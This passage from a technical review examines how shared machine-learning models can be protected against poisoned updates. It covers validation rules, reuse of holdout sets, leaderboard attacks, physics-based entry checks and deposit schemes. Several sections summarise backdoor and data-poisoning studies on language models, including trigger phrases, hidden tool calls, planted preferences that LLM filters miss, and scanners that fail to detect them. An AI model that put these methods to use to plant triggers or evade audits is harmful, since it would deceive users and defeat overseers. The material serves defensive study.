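A harmful update that fixes 1% of cases and breaks 3% passes validation on 50 examples with probability 0.97⁵⁰ − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 9%. A helpful update that fixes 3% and breaks 1% passes with probability 0.99⁵⁰ − 0.96⁵⁰, or only about 48%. If the stream is split evenly between the two kinds, 16% of the accepted updates are harmful. Each accepted harmful update lowers accuracy by two points and each accepted helpful one raises it by two, so the model gets worse on average once more than 84% of the stream is harmful.

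With 500 examples, the same rule lets through only about one in four million harmful updates. But the helpful update now passes only 0.7% of the time, because it breaks 1% of cases, or about five of the 500. More validation data makes small amounts of harm easier to detect, so a rule that tolerates no harm rejects almost every update.

### Rules that tolerate some harm

A rule can avoid this problem by comparing the number of errors an update fixes with the number it adds. The simplest version accepts any update that fixes more than it adds. A paired test requires stronger evidence, using only the decisions that changed to calculate how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided. If an update fixes 15 errors and adds five, the test accepts it at a 5% cut-off, because a fair coin would land heads 15 or more times in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time.

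| Acceptance rule | Harmful update, 50 examples | Helpful update, 50 examples | Harmful update, 500 examples | Helpful update, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error fixed, none added | 9% | 48% | under 0.01% | 0.7% |
| More errors fixed than added | 12% | 62% | 1% | 99% |
| Paired test with a 5% cut-off | under 0.01% | 1% | under 0.01% | 67% |

Fifty examples are too few for the paired test. These updates change about two decisions in 50, and even four corrections without a new error would happen by chance one time in 16. The spam-filter defence described earlier also used samples of only 50 validation messages, but it averaged its measurements over five such samples, and the attack emails in that study did far more damage than these updates.

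Proof-of-Improvement can accept updates that the strict rule in the table would reject, because it compares total scores. An update may miss one attack that the old model caught if it catches another that the old model missed. Suppose the 500 examples are half attacks and half normal transactions, the model starts at 80% on all four scores, and the changes fall evenly on both classes. Proof-of-Improvement then accepts the helpful update about 94% of the time and the harmful one less than 1% of the time.

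The difficulty returns if a rule protects many groups separately. If the 500 examples came from ten lending services, 50 from each, and the rule allowed no fall in accuracy at any service, the helpful update would pass only about 27% of the time. To protect each group, a platform needs either many more examples per group or a rule that allows some fall in accuracy within each one.

### Small, biased and mislabelled trusted sets

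Cao and colleagues varied the size of FLTrust's trusted set from 50 to 500 images, with 20 of 100 participants hostile. On handwritten digits, 100 images were enough to keep the error close to that of an unattacked model, and larger sets helped only slightly. So few images are probably enough because FLTrust compares the directions of updates and blends many of them in each of 2,000 rounds, so misjudging an update in one round has little lasting effect.

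The mix of examples mattered more than their number. Cao and colleagues took an increasing share of the 100 images from a single digit and measured the error on ordinary test images:

| Share of trusted images from one digit | No attack | Label flipping | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 25% | 90% |
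| 100% | 80% | 89% | 90% |

Moderate bias did little harm here, but how much bias is tolerable depends on the task. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the specially designed attack raised the error to 68% when 60% of the trusted images came from one class, compared with 20% when the trusted set was balanced. *XFED* (2026) reports the same tendency on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. A more biased trusted set made FLTrust less accurate without an attack and more vulnerable to an attack by 20% of participants.

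Even with a larger, balanced trusted set, the defence still needs honest participants. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), ten participants trained the last layer of a network that recognises sketches, while FLTrust's server held 1,000 clean sketches, 100 from each class. Hostile participants relabelled their circles as doughnuts. When three participants holding 64% of all the circles were hostile, the model trained with plain averaging mistook 12.6% of test circles for doughnuts. FLTrust reduced this to 0.8%, close to the rate without an attack. When all ten participants were hostile, the figure was 97.8% with either method.

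The server had 100 correctly labelled circles throughout that last test. FLTrust uses its trusted examples only to weight and rescale other people's updates, so when every update contains the same poison, it has only poisoned updates to combine. An accept-or-reject rule could have used the same circles to reject a model that misclassified nearly all of them.

Kritharakis and colleagues give a more general reason to want a large trusted set. Their guarantee depends on δ, the largest gap between the loss on the trusted data and the true loss. They state that, under suitable assumptions, δ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trusted examples. That looks optimistic, because the sampling error for even one fixed model normally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. At that slower rate, halving the error takes four times as many trusted examples.

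Wrong labels in the trusted set also weaken the test. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons its trusted data, and suggest that a company's employees collect and label a small set themselves. If 10% of the validation labels are wrong at random, a real gain of two percentage points appears as 1.6, and the rule needs about 56% more examples to detect it equally well. Deliberate mislabeling is worse than random error. If the validation set contains five thefts of one kind and three of them are labeled "normal", the rule rewards any update that makes the model miss all five.

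### How reuse wears out a validation set

Choosing the model with the highest validation score partly selects for luck, so that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The best score among them is typically 92% on 50 validation examples, about 84% on 500, and about 81% on 5,000, but the chosen model's true accuracy is still 80%.

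Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced this effect with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They kept the features that were slightly correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the validation set and 50% on new data. The validation score was badly wrong, even with 10,000 trusted examples, because the researchers had also used those examples to choose the features.

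An update stream can go wrong in the same way even when participants learn only whether each update was accepted. Feng and colleagues, several of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, studied this problem because medical software may change repeatedly after approval. In one simulation, they started with the best possible model, so every change was harmful. A simulated developer slightly raised or lowered the weights of irrelevant features and continued in any direction where changes were approved. The developer made 50 proposals, and the test set had 100 examples.

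The acceptance rule tested each proposal with an ordinary significance test at a 10% cut-off. In 75% of the runs, it approved at least one worse model. By the end, its tests indicated that the AUC, the ranking measure used in the hospital study, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. A paired test with a 5% cut-off would have the same weakness, since up to 50 of 1,000 useless updates could pass by chance.

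To prevent this, a rule has to allow for every model that its decisions might lead to. After one yes-or-no answer, a participant can continue in two ways, and after ten answers in 1,024. Nobody knows in advance which path the participant will take, so the validation set must be large enough to give a fair result on all of them. For a fixed model, the chance that validation accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than τ is at most e^(−2nτ²). With N possible models, keeping the total chance below 5% requires

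n ≥ ln(20N) / (2τ²).

The table applies this formula with τ set to five percentage points.

| Use of the validation set | Possible models | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test one model | 1 | 600 |
| Test 1,000 models fixed in advance | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Test 1,000 models in turn, stopping after five acceptances | 8.3 × 10¹² | 6,500 |
| Test 1,000 models in turn, with no limit on acceptances | 10³⁰¹ | 139,000 |

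Limiting acceptances saves so many examples because a participant learns very little from a long run of rejections. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a procedure called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about hidden data and stops after giving the rarer answer a set number of times. But a shared model protected this way can change only a few times before the platform needs new validation data.

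Feng and colleagues reduce this burden by dividing the permitted chance of error more carefully. The simplest correction divides it equally among all possible tests. With 15 proposals there are 32,767 possible tests, so each gets a cut-off of about 0.000003 when the overall limit is 10%. Their procedures instead give more of the allowance to likely paths, reuse the allowance of each successful test, and account for the many mistakes that successive models share. In the simulation with the harmful developer, these corrections kept the chance of approving any worse model to about 10%.

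The new procedures also approved more good updates. In another simulation, a developer retrained a model on new data and could propose 15 changes, which the rule tested on 800 examples. Equal division approved two changes on average, and the final model had an average AUC of 0.75. The best new procedure approved 5.5 on average, and the final model had an average AUC of 0.80. That procedure requires the developer to specify in advance how a hypothetical series of models would be trained. This is realistic for one manufacturer but difficult for a crowd of strangers.

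### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions face a similar problem, because contestants submit repeatedly and a public leaderboard scores every submission on the same hidden labels. In *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), if a submission beats the contestant's previous best score by more than a margin η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant learns only that the submission didn't improve by that margin.

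With η set to 0.05, the score can rise only about 20 times, whatever the number of submissions. This limit keeps the number of possible histories small. For k submissions and n hidden examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder's guaranteed error is higher than this, so a better method might be possible. On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can cause an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions, k.

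The attack behind that last figure requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than chance on the hidden labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) used this attack on a leaderboard with 1,000 labels and raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, but the Ladder resisted it.

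Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference between two submissions. But Zheng beat this version by swapping two answers at a time. When both swapped answers become correct, the score rises by 2/n, while the standard error of the change is only about 1.4/n, so the submission passes. An attacker on a shared model could try the same approach with updates that change only a few validation decisions, but a fixed minimum margin would block these updates.

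Many accounts also weaken the Ladder if each account has its own best score. Zheng proves that the error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. Comparing every update to a shared model with one public best score, whoever submits it, can avoid this problem. Sybil identities can then send more updates, but they don't get separate best scores.

The guarantee still requires a lot of data. Zheng suggests about 1,000 examples for a precision of ten percentage points and a million for one point, but these figures leave out constants and logarithms. With these included, the proof needs about 25,000 examples for ten-point precision at 95% confidence, even with one account and 1,000 submissions. The proof covers the worst possible attacker, so smaller sets may work well in practice.

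Honest participants may do much less damage. Blum and Hardt reran a photo-rating competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and 3,600 labels behind the public leaderboard. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original system. They suggest this is because people who use the hidden data only to check for a clear improvement already behave much as the Ladder would require.

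The margin is a practical problem for a shared model because training on one transaction rarely raises accuracy by a whole percentage point, let alone five. A platform using the Ladder would have to combine many transactions into each proposed update, but a harmful transaction could then go unnoticed among useful ones.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for checking many results on the same hidden examples, known as a holdout set. The user has full access to separate training data. For each question, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout set. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training answer, which reveals only that the two were close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Small random changes to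 the threshold make it harder to work out the exact holdout result from repeated questions.

Suppose the threshold is four percentage points and a model scores 90% on the training data. If it scores 88% on the holdout, Thresholdout returns 90%. If it scores 75% on the holdout, Thresholdout returns a number near 75%, and the person learns that the model has overfitted. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result and reported accuracy to within about the threshold of the true value.

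The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them draw on the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the limit as a number of bad hypotheses that grows with the square of the holdout's size. In an open system, attackers could use up this budget by submitting models that deliberately overfit the training data. Thresholdout would then stop answering honest participants too.

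Dwork and colleagues' formal guarantee requires far more data than their experiment used. With the constants in their proof, a holdout for 1,000 questions needs about seven million examples to keep every answer within five percentage points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. The experiment used 10,000 examples and less cautious settings than the proof requires. Feng and colleagues call the required sizes prohibitive for many applications, so they chose to release only approvals and rejections.

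### Hiding and replacing the examples

All these methods assume that participants can't see the validation labels, but the fraud detector's labels are public. An attacker's private tests don't use up the budget, and even Feng and colleagues' strictest correction would count only the updates the attacker submitted. Alhaidari and colleagues also record all four scores for each decision, which would reveal more than a yes or no even if the platform hid the examples.

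Hiding the set prevents participants from repeating the check themselves, although a platform can commit to a hidden set in advance so that nobody can swap it later. As a compromise, the platform could use hidden examples in batches. With 5,000 examples, it could judge updates on 500 at a time, retire each batch after a fixed number of acceptances, and then publish it so that anyone can check the past decisions. Retired examples could also join the training data. But the smaller batches would raise the standard error of each accuracy measurement from 0.57 to 1.8 percentage points for a model that is right 80% of the time.

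Replacing examples is easy when they are photographs anyone can label, but slow when they are rare events. The 298 attacks in Alhaidari and colleagues' collection span a little over five years, or about 56 a year. At that rate, collecting 96 new attacks for a validation set would take more than a year, even if the platform used none of them for training.

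## What harm can pass the test, and can checks on the data catch it?

An acceptance rule can detect only the errors that an update causes on the validation examples, so harm to other kinds of cases passes however strict the rule is. Checking the data behind an update can stop some of this harm before training, but only when the poisoned data violate a known constraint.

### The chance of missing a rare harm

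Suppose an update makes the model fail on a share q of all cases. A randomly chosen validation example is unaffected with probability 1 − q, so a set of n examples misses the harm entirely with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of cases harmed | 50 examples | 300 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 5% |
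| Only cases with a secret trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a poisoned update affects a fraction q of cases, a test needs about 3/q random examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. Even when the test includes one, Proof-of-Improvement may accept the update if it also corrects enough other errors.

The formula assumes that the set is a random sample. The fraud detector's stress test contains 96 attacks. If they were chosen at random, a method that accounts for 1% of thefts would be missing 38% of the time. But the detector's validation set is public, so a thief can look for a method that it omits. Any method invented after the set was collected will be missing from it.

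### Errors aimed at chosen cases

The spam filter described earlier is an example. Suppose a company bidding for a contract wants the customer's filter to block a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in that bid, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. The filter learns to associate those words with spam before the bid arrives.

Nelson and colleagues tested this focused attack on 20 legitimate emails, each with an initial inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails, guessing only 30% of the target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

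Reject On Negative Impact misses this attack. Testing each message's effect on more of the customer's old mail would help only if that mail included messages similar to the target. Earlier bids from the same rival might be similar enough, especially if they followed a common template. A platform can protect against this kind of harm by choosing validation examples for the cases it most needs to get right, but it has to anticipate those cases.

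### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes the model behave as the attacker wants. Without it, the model behaves normally. Ordinary validation examples don't contain the pattern, so a larger validation set doesn't help detect the backdoor.

The white-square trigger that Khan and Abusaqer tested on digits also worked on pictures of clothing and at poisoning rates up to 20%. It succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary clothing pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. A rule that allowed no loss of accuracy might have rejected some of these models, along with many honest updates.

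*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found the same pattern in a small add-on for a language model. With 23 poisoned examples, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, even with 50 poisoned examples.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how the amount of poison an attack needs changes with the model's size. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

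About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. This is probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. A low contamination rate is therefore poor protection against triggers. An open system that attracts more honest contributors may still be vulnerable to the same number of hostile ones.

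The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different trigger, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether triggers survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Later experiments give a more mixed picture:

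- *SilentCall* (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters to make hidden tool calls, in which the model uses outside software without the user noticing. None of the 161 training runs installed the behaviour reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.
- Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite for an attack that gives a model a hidden preference. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so the share mattered and the number did not.
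- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models that operate a computer. After further training on clean data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests containing the trigger. The smallest model did so on 13.1%.

Hu and colleagues answer the question about survival, at least for these models. Standard benchmarks would not have exposed the attack, because the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on them and the clean one 58.3%. But the attack was much weaker with few poisoned documents. With a different trigger, one run with 2,500 poisoned documents produced the command on only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% with 200 times as much poison. An attacker may therefore need far more than 250 documents to teach a complicated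 action reliably.

### Harmless-looking steps that add up

An attacker can also spread the harm over many updates. Suppose the fraud detector gives a certain kind of theft a probability of 0.90, and each hostile update lowers it by one percentage point. After 41 updates the probability is 0.49, and a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the theft. If the validation set has no similar theft, the attacker can make all 41 updates without lowering the validation score.

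Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a more sudden version in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps, then slightly altered the images it received over the next 1,000 steps. Accuracy stayed within its normal range, but the model became extremely sensitive to one batch of 100 images. When that batch arrived, accuracy fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in a single step. Poisoning one batch without this preparation reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

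The final batch, which broke the model, contained unaltered images with correct labels, so someone who inspected only that batch would find nothing wrong. The preparation phase supplied only 4.8% of the images used in training, so the attacker altered at most that share.

The attacker chose each alteration based on the model's current state, which anyone can observe if the model is public. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that spreading the effect over many model states avoids conspicuous changes to individual examples.

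An accept-or-reject rule tests an update before publishing the result, so unlike the system in this experiment, it would reject the final batch and users would never receive the broken model. However, the updates that prepared the model for the attack might already have passed, leaving a model that honest data can break. The rule might then have to reject useful updates one after another. Pang and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and requiring every update to improve a score could make the preparation much harder.

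### Physical laws as an entry condition

Testing the data before training avoids some of these problems, because false data may be inconsistent even when the resulting model scores well. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to water plants that jointly train an attack detector. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when it reconstructs new readings badly. A hostile plant can include readings from a real attack in its "normal" data so that the detector learns to ignore that attack.

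Readings from a water plant have to obey physical relations. If a tank has a base of 1.5 square metres and gains 3 litres in five seconds, its water level should rise by 2 millimetres. A report that the level fell would be suspect. A running pump should produce roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump should produce none.

Nijsse and colleagues' software derived such relations from clean recordings and set a tolerance for each, based on the errors in normal operation. A plant could contribute to a training round only if at most 1% of its rows of readings broke any relation.

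The main experiment used recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research. Ten simulated plants each received a different period of the same plant's record, and attackers controlled three of them. Real plants would differ more from one another, and each would need a trustworthy, clean recording to derive its own relations.

Without the entry check, the seven aggregation rules admitted very different numbers of updates trained on false data. The table covers four attacks, one that replayed old attack readings and three that fabricated new ones. The damage is the fall in recall on the attacks the hostile plants wanted to hide.

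| Rule | Poisoned updates admitted | Recall lost on hidden attacks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| FoolsGold | 73% to 100% | 4.0 and 6.0 in two of the attacks |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FLTrust | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |

Krum's loss came from discarding most of the honest plants' updates, not from poison. FLTrust did best, but its server needed its own trusted readings.

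The entry check rejected all the false data in this comparison and accepted all 25 sets of honest data from SWaT and two other water systems. In the worst honest set, 0.51% of rows broke a relation, so there was little room to tighten the limit. A 0.5% limit would have rejected that honest plant, and a 2% limit would have admitted nearly every attacker who adjusted the data to pass.

Nijsse and colleagues tested that kind of attacker too. The hostile plants knew all the relations and tolerances, and changed their false readings just enough to try to satisfy the check. With nine relations, 38 of 60 adjusted sets passed. But the adjustments weakened the poison, which alone removed 55% of the damage. Excluding the sets that still failed raised the reduction to 78%, averaged over five aggregation rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 97%.

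The detector's scores under plain averaging, averaged over 20 runs, put this recovery in context:

| Training | Overall F1 | Recall on hidden attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest plants only | 77.1% | 19.8% |
| With hostile plants, no check | 77.3% | 13.3% |
| With hostile plants adjusting their data, entry check on | 77.0% | 18.6% |

Overall F1 rose slightly under poisoning while recall on the hidden attacks fell by a third, so an acceptance rule based on F1 would not have caught the harm. The check recovered most of the lost recall, but the detector was poor at finding these attacks even without poisoning.

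The 78% figure may also be optimistic. Nijsse and colleagues first used five relations, which covered 12 of the 35 recorded attacks. With these, the check prevented little damage beyond what the attackers had already given up by adjusting their attacks. After seeing that the five relations missed a ten-hour attack, the team loosened the selection criteria and obtained nine, which covered 20 of the 35. Testing the nine relations on new attacks would be fairer.

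Some false data break none of the relations the check uses. Reordered genuine readings pass the check because nearly every row is still consistent with the one before it. In recordings from a boiler and steam turbine, the software found so few useful relations that the check admitted everything.

The check also can't detect tampering after training. A hostile plant could train on honest readings and then reverse the sign of its update. The entry check admitted all such attacks, and sign reversal cut recall by 7.1 percentage points under plain averaging. With FLTrust, no attack of this type cut recall by more than 1.5 points. Nijsse and colleagues therefore recommend combining an entry check with a robust aggregation rule.

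### Data that are valid but harmful

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies similar rules for models that predict the properties of molecules. Its check admits a record only if the written formula describes a chemically possible molecule and matches the accompanying diagram of atoms and bonds. The check made many published attacks much weaker because they relied on impossible molecules. But the researchers also built an attack from valid molecules, and it passed the check completely and still worked.

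Text has no equivalent of a mass balance, so a defender has to search for suspicious content. Draganov and colleagues tested such a search on a dataset of short, ordinary-looking answers that gave a model a hidden bias in favor of a chosen person, country or religion. They used another language model to remove suspicious examples, with a prompt that explained exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. It found fewer than 6% of the poisoned examples.

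Rewriting every answer didn't reliably help either. When the target was Ronald Reagan, GPT-4.1 named him as its favourite in 80% of tests after the researchers removed a random tenth of the data, and in 60% after they had every answer rewritten. None of the 11 data checks they tried consistently stopped the attack.

Every example in these datasets was poisoned in the main experiments, so the attack should be weaker in a stream with many honest contributions. But a version with a trigger worked when half the examples were clean, and an open system might face that much contamination.

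For the fraud detector, the most useful entry check may be to compare each submitted transaction with the public blockchain and reject it if the amount or time has been altered. This would stop much feature noise, but it wouldn't reveal a flipped label, because the blockchain doesn't show whether a transaction was theft. An attacker could also pass the check by carrying out a real but misleading transaction and submitting it accurately.

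### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

The water plants don't want to reveal their readings, which makes an entry check difficult to enforce. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Nijsse and colleagues used one as follows:

1. The plant publishes a digital fingerprint of a batch of 1,024 rows, which prevents it from changing the rows later.
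2. The server then chooses 32 rows at random.
3. The plant proves that those rows belong to the batch and that at most one of them breaks a physical relation. It reveals none of the readings.

Creating the proof took 12 seconds on a laptop-class processor, and checking it took 0.29 seconds. Honest batches passed 98.5% of the time, while the server caught 99.8% of batches containing replayed attack readings that the attacker hadn't adjusted. About 23% of the rows in those batches broke a relation. Violations are much harder to catch with 32 rows when fewer rows break a relation. If 5% of the rows did, five times the intended limit, the batch would still pass about half the time.

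The proof doesn't show that the readings came from real sensors or, more seriously, that the plant trained on them. A hostile plant can commit to an honest batch, pass the check, and submit an update trained on something else.

It is possible in principle to prove that an update came from a particular batch, but proving a whole training step currently takes a great deal of computation. Nijsse and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative, in which the server occasionally asks a plant to reveal its batch and repeats the training. These audits deter cheating only if plants can't predict them, and revealing the batch gives up some of the privacy the proof was meant to protect. The fraud detector avoids this particular gap because its contract receives the transaction and does the training itself.

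Other proofs check the server's work. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a server excluded outliers and averaged the remaining updates according to the published rules. The proof also hides which updates the server excluded, which gives attackers less feedback. But a server can follow the rules and still include a poisoned update that looks normal.

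### Rolling back and auditing later

A platform that discovers a problem can return to an earlier version of the model if it knows how far back to go. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, going back one step would restore 82% accuracy, but the model would still be vulnerable to the same batch. A safe version would have to come from before the 1,000 preparation steps. If participants vote to roll back, they may choose a version that seems to work well but is already damaged.

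Once someone has found an example of the harm, stored versions make it easier to find the updates responsible. Suppose version 0 recognises a certain theft and version 1,000 misses it. Testing version 500 narrows the search to half of the history, and about ten such tests find an update at which the model began to miss the theft. If the harm built up gradually, that update may be only the last of many that contributed, so the platform should also examine how the probability the model assigned to the theft changed across versions.

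Rebuilding from a safe version then means testing the later updates again, because the rule originally judged them against a damaged model.

Hidden triggers are harder to undo because they cause no visible failure until someone uses them. Some audits try to find them before that happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 language models with triggers that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

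Scanners that look for triggers can also miss poison that works without one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a scanner on 18 models that were biased on whole tasks and had no trigger. The scanner flagged none of them. Asking the model direct questions may work better in such cases. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of the version without a trigger, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well on models with triggers.

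Because neither data checks nor audits are reliable, Hu and colleagues recommend examining the commands of a model that operates a computer before they run. A platform that uses the fraud detector could similarly delay unusually large withdrawals, even when the detector classifies them as normal.

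## Who holds the validation set, and what does a bad update cost?

The validation set determines which updates count as improvements, so whoever chooses its examples largely controls the model. A company can have its own staff guard this set. A model that nobody owns has to rely on a sponsor, its participants or its own earlier learning. Many designs for such models also require a deposit, so that bad updates cost money.

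### A sponsor who pays for improvement

Harris and Waggoner's first financial mechanism needs an outside sponsor, such as a university or a company, that will pay for a good model. The sponsor deposits a bounty, divides a test set into 100 equal parts, and publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each part. A smart contract picks ten parts at random, and the sponsor has to reveal them. Participants then send their updates, each with a stake of one unit of currency. At the end, the sponsor reveals the other 90 parts, and the contract uses them to measure the loss of every version of the model.

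Each participant receives the loss before its update minus the loss after it. Suppose the loss starts at 0.5 and three updates change it to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3:

| Update | Loss before | Loss after | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The payments add up to the total fall in loss. Most of the third participant's 0.3 is for repairing the second participant's damage, and the second participant's fine covers that part. A participant therefore earns nothing extra by using false names to damage the model and then repair it. Someone who sent both the second and third updates would receive 0.1, the same as for moving the loss directly from 0.4 to 0.3.

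For a larger bounty, the contract repeats the calculation once per unit and drops anyone whose balance has fallen below one unit. With a bounty of ten, the first participant gains 1.0 and the third gains 1.2, but the second loses only 0.2 because it drops out after the first pass. A larger bounty therefore raises the rewards for good updates but not the fine for bad ones, which can never exceed the one-unit stake.

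In this example, the contract pays out two units of the bounty and permanently keeps the other eight. Harris and Waggoner chose this wasteful design because a sponsor who could recover the remainder would profit from a test set on which nobody could improve.

A dishonest sponsor could also mislabel the test set, join anonymously with updates that match the false labels, and collect the honest participants' stakes. Revealing ten of the test set's 100 parts early gives participants a chance to notice and leave. If 20 parts contain false labels, a random ten will include none of them about 10% of the time. With five such parts, the chance rises to 58%, and five could be enough to misrepresent one rare kind of theft.

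This mechanism sets payments but doesn't filter updates, so each one enters the model on arrival. If the round had ended after the second update, users would have had a model with a loss of 0.6, worse than at the start. Harris and Waggoner based the payments on prediction markets, where traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which later trades only partly undo a manipulation, and markets with more traders are harder to manipulate. A shared model with few contributors might similarly stay damaged for some time.

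### The current model as judge

Harris and Waggoner's second mechanism needs no sponsor, because it uses the current model's predictions to determine refunds. A contributor submits a labelled example with a deposit and waits, perhaps for a week. If the model's prediction then matches the label, the contract refunds the deposit and counts the example as verified. If it doesn't match, other contributors can claim shares of the deposit in proportion to their own verified examples. Someone with 30 of the 100 verified examples could take 30% of it. The required deposit rises when updates arrive in quick succession, which makes a sudden flood of updates expensive.

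The waiting period gives other people time to submit corrections, but the model has to be fairly accurate from the start. If attackers gain control of the model, its predictions match their flipped labels, so they recover their deposits and honest contributors lose theirs.

Submitting new information is risky even without an attack. The fraud detector may classify a new kind of theft as normal until it has learned from several reports, so the first person to report it could lose the deposit. Contributors can avoid this risk by submitting only examples the model already gets right. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that this could bias the model towards what it has already learned.

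Harris (2020), in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, simulated this mechanism with three kinds of classifier:

- naive Bayes, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence;
- nearest centroid, which picks the class whose average example is closest;
- the perceptron, a linear classifier that changes its weights only when it disagrees with a submitted label.

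Each classifier learned to recognise fake news, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and tell running from cycling in fitness-tracker data. It started with 10% of the training data. One honest agent and one hostile agent, each with 10,000 units of currency, then submitted the rest, and the hostile agent flipped every label.

The honest agent made a profit in all nine combinations, partly by claiming the hostile agent's deposits. The hostile agent always lost money, including most or all of its balance on the film reviews. Accuracy held up in every case except the perceptron on the fitness data, where it fell sharply several times before recovering. Harris suggests that the perceptron got too little reinforcement from honest examples. It does not update on an honest label that it already predicts, whereas a flipped label contradicts a correct prediction and moves the weights.

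The attack was fairly mild. The hostile agent submitted an update every 60 minutes on average and the honest agent every ten, so the contamination rate would be about 14%, or one update in seven, if both used every opportunity. The hostile agent was willing to pay about twice as much per deposit as the honest agent but had no more money in total. Harris and Waggoner concede that a wealthy and determined attacker can corrupt the model, and Harris left the cost of stopping a much richer attacker to future work.

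The honest agent also relied on a test set, which the mechanism was supposed to make unnecessary. Before submitting, it checked the model's recent accuracy. It always submitted when accuracy was 85% or higher, but only 75% of the time when accuracy was 60%. Without that check, it could have kept paying deposits to a model that the attacker had already taken over.

### Stakes and votes in Proof-of-Improvement

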